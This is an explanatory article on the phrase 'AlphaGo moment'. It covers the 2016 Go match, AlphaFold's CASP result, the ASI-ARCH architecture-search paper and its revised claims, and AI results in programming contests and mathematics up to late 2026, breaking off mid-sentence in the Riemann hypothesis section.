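# "AlphaGo moment": the phrase for AI's sudden superhuman debut in a field

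## The 2016 match and what the phrase claims

An "AlphaGo moment" is a public demonstration that an artificial intelligence (AI) system outperforms human experts in some field, usually one where people had expected humans to stay ahead for years. The name comes from AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go made by DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Writers now also use the phrase for fields other than games. For example, "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery," a paper from July 2025, describes software that designs neural networks.

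It is unclear who first used the phrase figuratively, and more than one person may have coined it. Korean has a harsher expression for the match itself, the "AlphaGo shock", which 권 (2026) used in the Segye Ilbo newspaper article *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

### How AlphaGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and can capture the other's stones by enclosing them. Black moves first, so White gets a few extra points, called *komi*, in compensation.

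In principle, a computer could play a game like Go perfectly by following every line of play to its end and working backwards, taking the best move for itself at each turn and assuming the best reply. Programs have solved checkers. Chess is too big for that, but IBM's Deep Blue still beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching many moves ahead and scoring the positions it reached with rules of thumb. Go is larger again. Sarah Dean's essay *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) gives figures of about 150 moves in a game and about 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10³⁶⁰ nodes. The observable universe holds an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms. Programmers also lacked good rules of thumb for telling who is ahead in the middle of a game of Go, so cutting the search short did not help much either.

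DeepMind's program learned that judgement from examples and then searched a small part of the tree. The engineers first trained a neural network to imitate strong human players, using about 30 million of their moves from an online Go server. Given a board position, this *policy network* estimates how likely a strong human would be to play each possible move. On its own, it won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that used no deep learning and rarely beat the strongest amateurs or professionals.

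The network then learned by trial and error, playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the moves it had chosen slightly more probable if it had won and slightly less probable if it had lost. After more than a million of these games, the network won 85% of its games against Pachi, still without looking ahead.

The engineers then had the improved policy play another 30 million games against itself. They took one position from each game and trained a second network, the *value network*, to predict the winner from that position. The value network estimates who would win if the self-play policy played both sides. This approximates the result under perfect play, for which nobody has data.

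In a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that samples lines of play instead of trying them all. At each step down the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result so far of the lines through that move, and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability that the imitation network gives the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with the moves a strong human would be likely to play, and the bonus for each move shrinks as the search tries it more often. The value network scores the new positions the search reaches, and a faster, cruder policy plays some of them out to the end of the game for a second estimate.

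Most of these components were standard. Go programs, including Pachi, had used Monte Carlo tree search since the 2000s. According to Dean, the new idea was to add the learned networks to that search, at very large scale and with a lot of careful engineering. The resulting program won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs.

### Five games in Seoul

Lee and AlphaGo played on even terms, with the usual komi of 7.5 points and two hours each on the clock. AlphaGo won the first three games, and in the second it played move 37, which people still talk about.

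Move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone set diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections from two DeepMind researchers. David Silver, who led the project and was in Seoul, said that Go players were so shocked that they suspected the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching in the London office, where a colleague who knew both Go and the program was narrating the games. The narrator stopped short, and the room spent the next hour or two guessing what the plan could be. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose. He said afterwards that the move had changed his mind about the program: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

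DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The number came from AlphaGo's imitation network, so it measures how rarely strong players on one server would have chosen that point in that position. It doesn't measure how good the move was, though people often repeat it as if it measured genius. The search used the same network to decide where to look, so move 37 started with almost no bonus in the search. AlphaGo chose it anyway because the lines that followed from it scored well.

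Lee won the fourth game with a surprise of his own. His move 78 wedged a white stone between two black ones, and AlphaGo's play deteriorated. According to IT Brew (2025), Silver cancelled the next day's sightseeing so that the team could look for a bug, but they found none. Team member Ioannis Antonoglou concluded that the only "bug" was Lee's ingenuity. AlphaGo won the fifth game, and the fourth remains its only official loss to a human.

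The size of the audience is uncertain. On the match's tenth anniversary, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that over 200 million people had watched, but he did not explain how they were counted. Press accounts give 280 million for China alone, which conflicts with his figure unless one reads "over 200 million" very generously.

### Five parts of the comparison

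Calling a later result an AlphaGo moment means claiming that it resembles this match, and readers can check that claim on five points.

The test was public, and DeepMind had agreed to the opponent, the rules and the number of games beforehand, so it could not report the wins and hide the loss. The human baseline, meaning the people a system is measured against, was at the very top. Lee had won more international titles than anyone except his compatriot Lee Changho. The margin was clear, at 4–1. The result was a surprise because it came years before specialists had expected it. The superiority also lasted, which is the only one of these five features that nobody could have known on the day. Human players did not train for a year and retake the lead.

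"Deep Blue moment" is the same comparison drawn from chess, but the two events differ in important ways. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½, and its strength came from search and from chess knowledge that people had built in. In January 2016, before the Seoul match, the computer scientist Bart Selman compared the two machines in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016). He thought AlphaGo was the bigger advance in AI technique because it combined deep learning with search. He still ranked Deep Blue higher in absolute performance because it had beaten the best human in the world and AlphaGo had not. AlphaGo's win in Seoul removed most of that reservation, and its 3–0 win over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017 removed the rest.

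A "Move 37 moment" is an idea that experts would not have had, and it needs no opponent. Hassabis uses the phrase this way for AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent that found a new way to multiply matrices. A system could have a Move 37 moment and still lose the match, or it could have an AlphaGo moment without one by beating every living expert with ordinary moves and fewer mistakes.

### How sudden was it?

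Specialists had about six weeks' warning before the public saw AlphaGo play in March 2016. In late January, DeepMind announced that the program had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. (Accounts that give a different score also count faster, informal games, of which Fan won two.) Fan was a professional but much weaker than Lee, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told Conn that it was hard to say whether Fan's defeat was as big an event as Kasparov's. Russell also noted that Fan had not won any of the five games, and he would not predict that humans would stay ahead much longer. Selman thought superhuman play was now probably within reach. These readers of the January result therefore already thought AlphaGo might beat Lee, and the announcement about Fan was the greater shock to them.

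That shock seems to have been genuine. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, told Conn that researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but had not expected it so soon. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that many experts had not expected it within the next decade. Plaat (2026) also writes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that experts expected to wait at least ten years for grandmaster-level play. But all three made these statements after the news, and none cited a forecast written beforehand. Their statements are good evidence that people in the field were surprised, but weaker evidence for the exact figure of a decade, which Hassabis repeats.

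The record of playing strength looks more like a series of steps than a single jump. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, made Go programs much stronger. Plaat writes that they then stagnated for years at around the level of a strong amateur, and Google DeepMind also describes the best earlier programs as amateurs. Deep networks then took programs past a European champion and past Lee. Anyone extrapolating from the plateau could reasonably have guessed that beating a top professional would take ten more years. Deep networks had meanwhile been improving in other fields, above all image recognition, but that progress did not show in the strength of Go programs during the plateau.

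### Has the lead lasted?

DeepMind's next programs widened the gap with human players. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned from self-play alone, without human games. AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and MuZero (2020) extended it to Atari video games without needing the rules in advance. Human players also improved, though not enough to match the programs. Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that people played better as they adopted ideas from superhuman programs, and the shoulder hit on the fifth line is now, in Silver's words, "part of Go knowledge".

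In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, a very strong open-source program, by two games to one. Headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* left out the handicap and made the result sound like a reversal of 2016.

Shin played Black and placed two stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received half a point of komi instead of the usual 7.5. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, in an interview with the blogger Frank Lantz, valued this handicap at about 18 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours a game, plus overtime at 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. Morse also said the organisers had toned down some of the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives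 a handicap.

| Game | Result, with Shin taking two stones |
|---|---|
| 1 (17 July) | KataGo won; Shin resigned after 245 moves |
| 2 (19 July) | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 (21 July) | Shin won by 11.5 points |

The first result comes from *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026). The second comes from *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), which notes that no professional had beaten KataGo in an official game before, even with a two-stone handicap. The third comes from *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026), which states that the conditions were not equal.

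Shin did remarkably well by the standards of such games. Morse told Lantz that FineArt, another top program, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals and usually loses by only a point or a few. Those games allow a minute a move, so Shin's five hours account for some of the difference, though it is hard to say how much. In the third game, his best, Shin began some 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so KataGo gained only about 7 points on him. Since a fair komi is around 7.5, Morse noted that this implied Shin could have held KataGo close by moving first with no komi to pay, but he said he did not really believe it. Shin deliberately gave up some of his big lead to simplify the position, which would be too risky in an even game. The series is consistent with the view in Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the series from a Go teaching site,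 that humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms, and that the handicap and extra time were there to make the chances roughly equal.

The programs' superiority does have limits. Tony Wang and other researchers trained an AI specifically to beat KataGo, and found that KataGo badly misjudged which groups of stones were safe when one group encircled another. Humans could easily learn to exploit this, though Shin did not use the trick. KataGo's developers have since trained it on such positions, and Morse says the obvious versions of the trick no longer work, though he expects that many subtler weaknesses remain.

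The sponsors want to hold the match every year. Morse expects that the next one may keep the two-stone handicap but let KataGo compute during its opponent's turns and use its handicap settings.

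## Scientific research: protein folding and neural network design

The rules of Go determine who wins, but in research someone has to choose the test, the competing systems and the scoring method. The result is easier to trust when that person did not also build the system. In 2020, outside scientists scored AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, without knowing whose predictions they were scoring. In 2025, a research team tested its own system for designing neural networks and put "AlphaGo Moment" in the title of its paper.

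### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can measure this shape, most often by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein, but a single structure can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2020, public databases held about 180 million protein sequences but only about 170,000 measured structures.

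The chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in 1972 that a protein's amino acid sequence should fully determine its shape, so in principle a computer could work out the shape from the sequence. As in Go, trying every possibility is hopeless. *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of the result, cites Cyrus Levinthal's estimate that a typical protein has 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes.

Amino acids that touch in a folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves. Suppose one is positively charged and the other negatively charged. If a mutation flips the first charge, the protein may no longer fold unless another mutation flips the second. A program can therefore compare the sequences of related proteins to estimate which parts of the chain lie close to each other. The first AlphaFold used a neural network to predict the distances between amino acids, then a separate, conventional step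 to find a shape that fitted them. For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind trained a single network that predicts the final structure from the related sequences and refines its prediction several times.

### A blind test

By the end of the 1990s, biologists had seen many methods for predicting protein structure work in published papers but fail on other proteins. John Moult, a computational biologist, co-founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994 to bring more rigour. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* (2020), the organisers release the sequences of about 100 proteins or parts of proteins, and teams have several weeks to submit their predictions. Laboratories have measured or are still measuring the structures, but have not published them. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements.

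AlphaFold 2 entered anonymously in 2020 as "group 427", but the assessor Andrei Lupas said that he and most others had guessed who it was. This probably mattered little, because the main score is calculated and the teams could not look up the answers.

That score, the Global Distance Test (GDT), runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of amino acids that the program places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, about the size of an atom.) A random prediction scores around 20, and one with the right overall fold but wrong details scores perhaps 70. Moult informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with laboratory methods.

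In 2016, the best teams scored about 40 on the hardest proteins. The first AlphaFold won in 2018, scoring up to about 60 on them. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median score was 87.0 on these proteins and 92.4 overall. John Jumper, who led the project, said in MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* that AlphaFold 2 led the next team by 25 points on the hardest proteins, up from a lead of around six in 2018. Moult said AlphaFold 2 scored about 90 on moderately difficult proteins, while the best of the other teams scored about 75.

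AlphaFold succeeded in 2020 on targets that the assessors judged to be the hardest yet, according to the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a blog post by a doctoral student who attended the conference. The organisers worried that DeepMind might have cheated, so Lupas gave DeepMind a protein whose structure his own laboratory had failed to work out in ten years, which meant nobody could have leaked the answer. With AlphaFold's prediction, his team made sense of its old X-ray data in half an hour.

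AlphaFold competed against other programs, some of them with experts helping to make the predictions, rather than a human champion like Lee Sedol. The predictions were judged against laboratory measurements. AlphaFold 2 easily beat the other programs, but it only matched the laboratories, and did so for about two-thirds of its predictions, which scored above 90. CASP could not have shown it to be more accurate than the laboratories, because a prediction loses points wherever it differs from the laboratory structure, even if the prediction is right. The Oxford post describes a case in which Osnat Herzberg's group noticed that AlphaFold's model differed from theirs at one amino acid, checked, and found that they had misread their data.

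### A larger step than an "ImageNet moment"

David Baker compared AlphaFold with DeepMind's work on Go on the day of the announcement, 30 November 2020, telling MIT Technology Review that it was "an amazing achievement, like what they did with Go." His group at the University of Washington had finished a "very distant second". Fortune (2020) traced the project to a late-night walk four years earlier, when Demis Hassabis raised the idea with AlphaGo's David Silver. Kvarkadabra's *From Move 37 to Nobel Prize* paired the two achievements again after AlphaFold's creators won the Nobel Prize. Uses of the exact phrase "AlphaGo moment" for AlphaFold are hard to find, either from that time or since.

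Others called AlphaFold 2 an "ImageNet moment". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the phrase refers to the point when researchers see deep learning beat their field's older methods, as it did in image recognition in 2012. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who also competed in CASP, thought the comparison understated AlphaFold 2. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he pointed out that the nearest thing to an ImageNet moment for proteins had come in 2016, when a paper by Jinbo Xu showed the first real benefit from deep learning. By 2020, about half the CASP teams mentioned deep learning in their summaries, so researchers hardly needed persuading. AlQuraishi considered the 2012 advance in image recognition incremental by comparison, and likened AlphaFold 2 to reaching the image-recognition accuracy of 2020 in 2012.

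AlQuraishi's surprise is well documented because he had published a forecast in 2018. He wrote that programs would get the overall shape of proteins right in about four years, which he equates with a median score between 70 and 90 in 2022. DeepMind passed the top of that range two years early. He had not privately expected scores above 90 on most proteins until the late 2020s. He also had little reason to flatter DeepMind, which had made part of his research obsolete and which he criticised for revealing almost nothing about its method at the conference.

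### What "solved" left out

The CASP organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist at the California Institute of Technology, objected in ZME Science (2020) that protein folding was not solved by any means. Much of this disagreement is about what "the problem" meant. AlQuraishi thought AlphaFold 2 could predict the structure of an ordinary single chain reasonably well more than 90% of the time if it had sequences of related proteins to work from. AlphaFold 2 did not model several proteins bound together, or metals and other helper molecules that change a protein's shape. It also predicted only the final shape, not how the chain folds into it.

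Only five of its predictions scored below 70, and they reflect these limits. Three were of proteins that form part of a larger complex. The other two were of proteins whose structures laboratories had determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, which is often used on proteins too floppy to have one definite shape.

AlQuraishi expected engineering to close most of the gaps now that the central idea worked, but he said working out the folding process might take five years or a hundred. So far he looks right. In July 2022, DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly all catalogued proteins, and AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, models proteins together with other molecules such as DNA and RNA. But the 2024 magazine feature *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* notes that these tools still could not simulate how a protein changes over time or behaves inside a cell.

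### "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery"

Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each word with all the words before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention replaces those comparisons with a fixed-size memory that the model updates at each word. Doubling the text then only doubles the computation, but the model can lose details that don't fit in the memory. Researchers have proposed many rules for what to store and what to forget. One of the best known, DeltaNet, looks up what the memory already holds and writes only a correction.

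*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that uses language models to search for better neural network designs, starting from DeltaNet. Xu, Liu and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2025 as "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery" and changed the title in October 2026.

The system works in a loop:

1. One language model reads the records of five earlier experiments, along with relevant ideas from a library that the team extracted from nearly 100 human papers. It then proposes a new design and writes the code.
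2. The system trains a small network with that design. If the code fails, the model gets the error back and has to fix it.
3. The system scores the design on how well it predicts text, how it does on standard tests, and how another language model rates its novelty, complexity and efficiency.
4. A further language model analyses the result, comparing it with closely related designs, and its report goes into the records for later rounds.

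The first version of the paper reports 1,773 such experiments on networks of about 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Of these designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both text prediction and test scores. Since about three in four designs succeeded, DeltaNet was probably not very hard to beat at that size. In a second round, the team trained about 400 of the designs at a larger size, counted 106 as state of the art, and chose five finalists for longer training. The search and the second round each took about 10,000 GPU hours, for the total of 20,000 given in the original abstract.

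That abstract called ASI-ARCH the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research" and likened its designs to AlphaGo's move 37. The comparison to move 37 does not fit the paper's own analysis well, because the best designs mostly recombined established techniques. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of the ideas in each design, and it classed only 6.6% of the components in the 106 best designs as original, against 10.4% in the rest.

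The current abstract no longer mentions superintelligence, move 37 or a claimed "scaling law for scientific discovery", and it gives the number of designs as 105. That lower count predates the new title. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by an overlapping team, had already reported it in March.

### How much better were the designs?

The two versions test their finalists at different sizes. These are average scores, in percent, on sets of standard language tests:

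| Design | First version, 340 million parameters | Current version, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI-designed finalist | 48.51 | 52.01 |
| Lowest AI-designed finalist | 48.18 | 51.11 |
| Mamba2 (human-designed) | 47.84 | 51.38 |
| DeltaNet (human-designed) | 46.54 | 51.04 |

In the current version, the best AI design gains 0.97 points over DeltaNet and Mamba2 gains 0.34. The abstract correctly reports an improvement "nearly three times" as large as Mamba2's. In the first version the gains were 1.97 and 1.30, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio rose because Mamba2's gain over DeltaNet shrank to 0.34, while the best AI design's lead over Mamba2 barely changed, from 0.67 points to 0.63. One of the five finalists now scores below Mamba2, whereas all five scored above it in the first version.

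Critics of the first version suspected that the record-setting designs had just been lucky. Training a network involves random choices, so the same design can score differently on a second attempt, and picking the best of hundreds of noisy results will select some lucky ones. The small-scale tests used 500 questions from each of seven tests. The choice of questions alone gave the average a standard error of about 0.8 points, more than the 0.37-point difference between DeltaNet and its successor, Gated DeltaNet. The rankings also shifted with network size. HyenaMAFR's lead over Gated DeltaNet fell from 4.09 points in a small network to 1.28 in a larger one, while OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter's lead grew from 0.43 to 2.48.

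Luck is unlikely to explain everything, though. The team trained its five finalists afresh for the last comparison, and in the first version all five beat all three human designs. If the eight designs were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 56 times. A bigger worry is that the final comparison reused the tests that had guided the search, so the system may have found designs that suit those tests in particular. CASP rules out this kind of fitting by withholding the answers. In the first version, more than half of the best design's gain over DeltaNet came from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions on which DeltaNet did unusually badly.

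The current version reports reruns of the search, each with 120 results from small networks. These help show whether the search makes progress when run again. They don't include repeated training of the finalists, DeltaNet, and Mamba2, so they can't show whether a lead of 0.63 points would hold if those models were trained again. The current version also adds measurements of speed and memory use, which are important for designs meant to be efficient.

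Another group has found some evidence that AI agents can find competitive network designs. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AI agents, each briefed in a different discipline, and trained only 63 candidate designs during the search. They then compared the best one with three human designs at 1.3 billion parameters, giving each the same computing budget. It had the best average in every category, including tests on finding facts in real documents, which they had kept out of the search. But its lead over the best human design was 0.63 points on common-sense questions and 0.24 on the document tests, and each network was trained only once. Liu and colleagues cite ASI-ARCH but did not include its designs in the comparison, so their result does not check its 105 designs.

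Authors in other fields have announced similar moments. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026), an NVIDIA paper on processor design, predicts that by April 2028 purely human-driven research in that field will be as obsolete as human chess players competing against engines.

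## Programming and mathematics: from contests to open problems

A contest resembles AlphaGo's match in Seoul more closely than most research does, because it has human opponents, a fixed date and rules set in advance. But the organisers already know the answers, and contestants have only hours to find them, while experts often work on a question for months or years. An open problem has no opponent and usually no agreed conditions, but solving one is stronger evidence that AI has surpassed experts, because every expert who tried had failed.

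### Programming contests and finished software

In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university students. The best of the 139 human teams solved 11. Teams have five hours to write their programs, and a program counts only if it works perfectly. Google DeepMind's entry, a version of its Gemini model, solved 10, which would have put it second among the human teams.

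One of those 10 problems, which no human team solved, was to find the fastest way to fill a set of reservoirs through a network of ducts, each of which could be open, closed or partly open. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, explain that Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value. For any fixed set of priorities, a standard technique finds the best setting of the ducts. The minimax theorem then reduces the original problem to finding the priorities that constrain the flow most, which a program can do quickly.

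Quoc Le, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that the result was equivalent to Deep Blue for chess and AlphaGo for Go. In the same report, Stuart Russell called claims of epochal significance overblown, and Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, asked how much computing power the system had needed. The human baseline was also lower than in AlphaGo's Seoul match, since the contestants were students. Lin and Cheng put a similar version of Gemini level with the world's top 20 competitive programmers. The ICPC confirmed that DeepMind's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

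Two months earlier, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had won a different kind of contest, the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, with OpenAI's entry in second place. The contestants had ten hours for a single optimisation problem. Finding a perfect answer was impractical, so they kept improving their programs to raise their scores.

Neither contest tests whether AI helps people finish useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. The study measured people working with AI, so it does not show whether people or AI program better, but it suggests that writing code was only one of the things holding up releases. In a contest, someone else has already decided what the program should do and written the tests.

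### From the Olympiad to research

DeepMind has a ceremonial gong for important results. According to The New York Times' *Move Over, Mathematicians, Here Comes AlphaProof*, staff rang it for AlphaGo in 2016, for AlphaZero in 2017, and in 2024 for a system that did well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A year later, systems from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores by solving five of the Olympiad's six problems. Five pupils still did better, with perfect scores.

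Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, warned that week against reading too much into the medals. In a comment reposted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), he pointed out that contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, while good research takes months or years. On whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was clearly on the horizon, he wrote, "Obviously not." He added that some or all of the obstacles to AI research might soon disappear, so he was judging the evidence at the time, not predicting that AI would fail. Sixteen months later, one of Anthropic's mathematicians and the company's AI model, Claude, produced a proof.

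In March 2025, Litt bet a colleague that AI would not be able to write a paper at the level of the best human mathematicians by 2030. He put the chance that it would at 25%. A year later, New Scientist (2026) reported that he expected to lose. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

Several results in between help explain why he changed his mind. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research-level questions, chosen because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved over half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). These questions were much closer to research than Olympiad problems are, but the organisers had still picked them for the challenge.

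Other systems took on open mathematical problems. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, Hassabis's example of a Move 37 moment, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. In 2026, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196 on a list of more than 1,000 left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Nature reported that the strategy surprised specialists, and that Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University compared it with chess. Because the idea itself impressed them, this too is closer to a Move 37 moment than to an AlphaGo moment. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a better-known Erdős conjecture, from 1946, about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

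On 19 July, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's Fable 5 model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. One counterexample is enough to disprove this, and anyone can check it by calculation. Alpöge's fit in a single social media post, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*.

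Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) two days later that AI still could not write a delicate 150-page proof with hundreds of steps. He said language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. One remedy is to make the model write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step and reject the proof if any step is missing.

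### The Navier–Stokes equations

In September 2026, OpenAI used this approach on one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

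Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure (divided by its density), *ν* its viscosity and *f* any outside force, such as gravity. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. A blow-up could not happen in a real fluid, which is made of molecules, but it would mean that the equations sometimes fail to describe real fluids.

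The official Navier–Stokes problem has four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them settles it. Under A and B, smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts. Under C and D, some smooth force makes a smooth flow break down. The two statements in each pair differ only in the shape of the space. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In its solution, a fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretching "like spaghetti" and speeding up as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite.

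The force makes it easy to write down a flow that blows up, because one can choose almost any flow and use the equations to calculate the *f* that would produce it. But *f* would normally blow up too. For it to stay smooth, the other terms must cancel precisely even as they become enormous.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed the strategy for this over several years without AI. They combined an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into one solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but their combined force was rough. The remaining step was to make it smooth, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

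Two groups then took that step with AI. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge spent about a year extending the Madrid pair's work with several language models. On 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations. OpenAI started on 1 September and assigned groups of agents to each version of the Navier–Stokes problem. About 100 agents first solved a version of the Euler problem, and the staff passed that solution to the groups working on Navier–Stokes. The staff also shared each group's most useful ideas with others. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and translating it into Lean took another 17 hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

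Just before midnight on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster released the Euler result with a statement that included the line "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* applied the comparison to the Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster, however, was writing about how much a mathematician and a language model could now do together in a month, whereas Deep Blue won by playing against the human expert.

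Many experts had thought of the problem without the force, and most write the equations without it. Scientific American notes that some may therefore feel OpenAI solved the problem through a loophole. But the official wording allows the force, and the proof satisfies that wording. The proof leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with no force acting on it, so A and B could in principle still be true. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's on 20 November.

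### The dispute over credit

OpenAI acknowledges that it began its effort after hearing rumours, which it later traced to Buckmaster and Alpöge, that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumours were wrong about what the pair had proved, but they gave OpenAI a reason to think a solution was within reach, whereas AlphaGo's engineers had no such hint.

Buckmaster's more serious question was whether his drafts had helped OpenAI. He and Alpöge had been putting them into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and he said OpenAI would not tell him whether it had trained on those sessions. He also wrote that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, but at first it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, OpenAI said in a statement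 that it was "impossible" that Buckmaster's prompts from the last two months had influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the pair's breakthrough in August but not the earlier months of their project.

Bubeck said that OpenAI had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way. Its solution, unlike the pair's, used no outside force. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to theirs. This doesn't settle whether private data played a part. The published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa was available to everyone, and people disagree much less about its importance. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called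 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. In September 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* described the problem as "apparently" settled. The institute's latest statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December), announces no award and defends an "unhurried" evaluation based on both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

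### The Riemann hypothesis

The December statement also covers a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of it that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 while studying how the prime numbers are distributed. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

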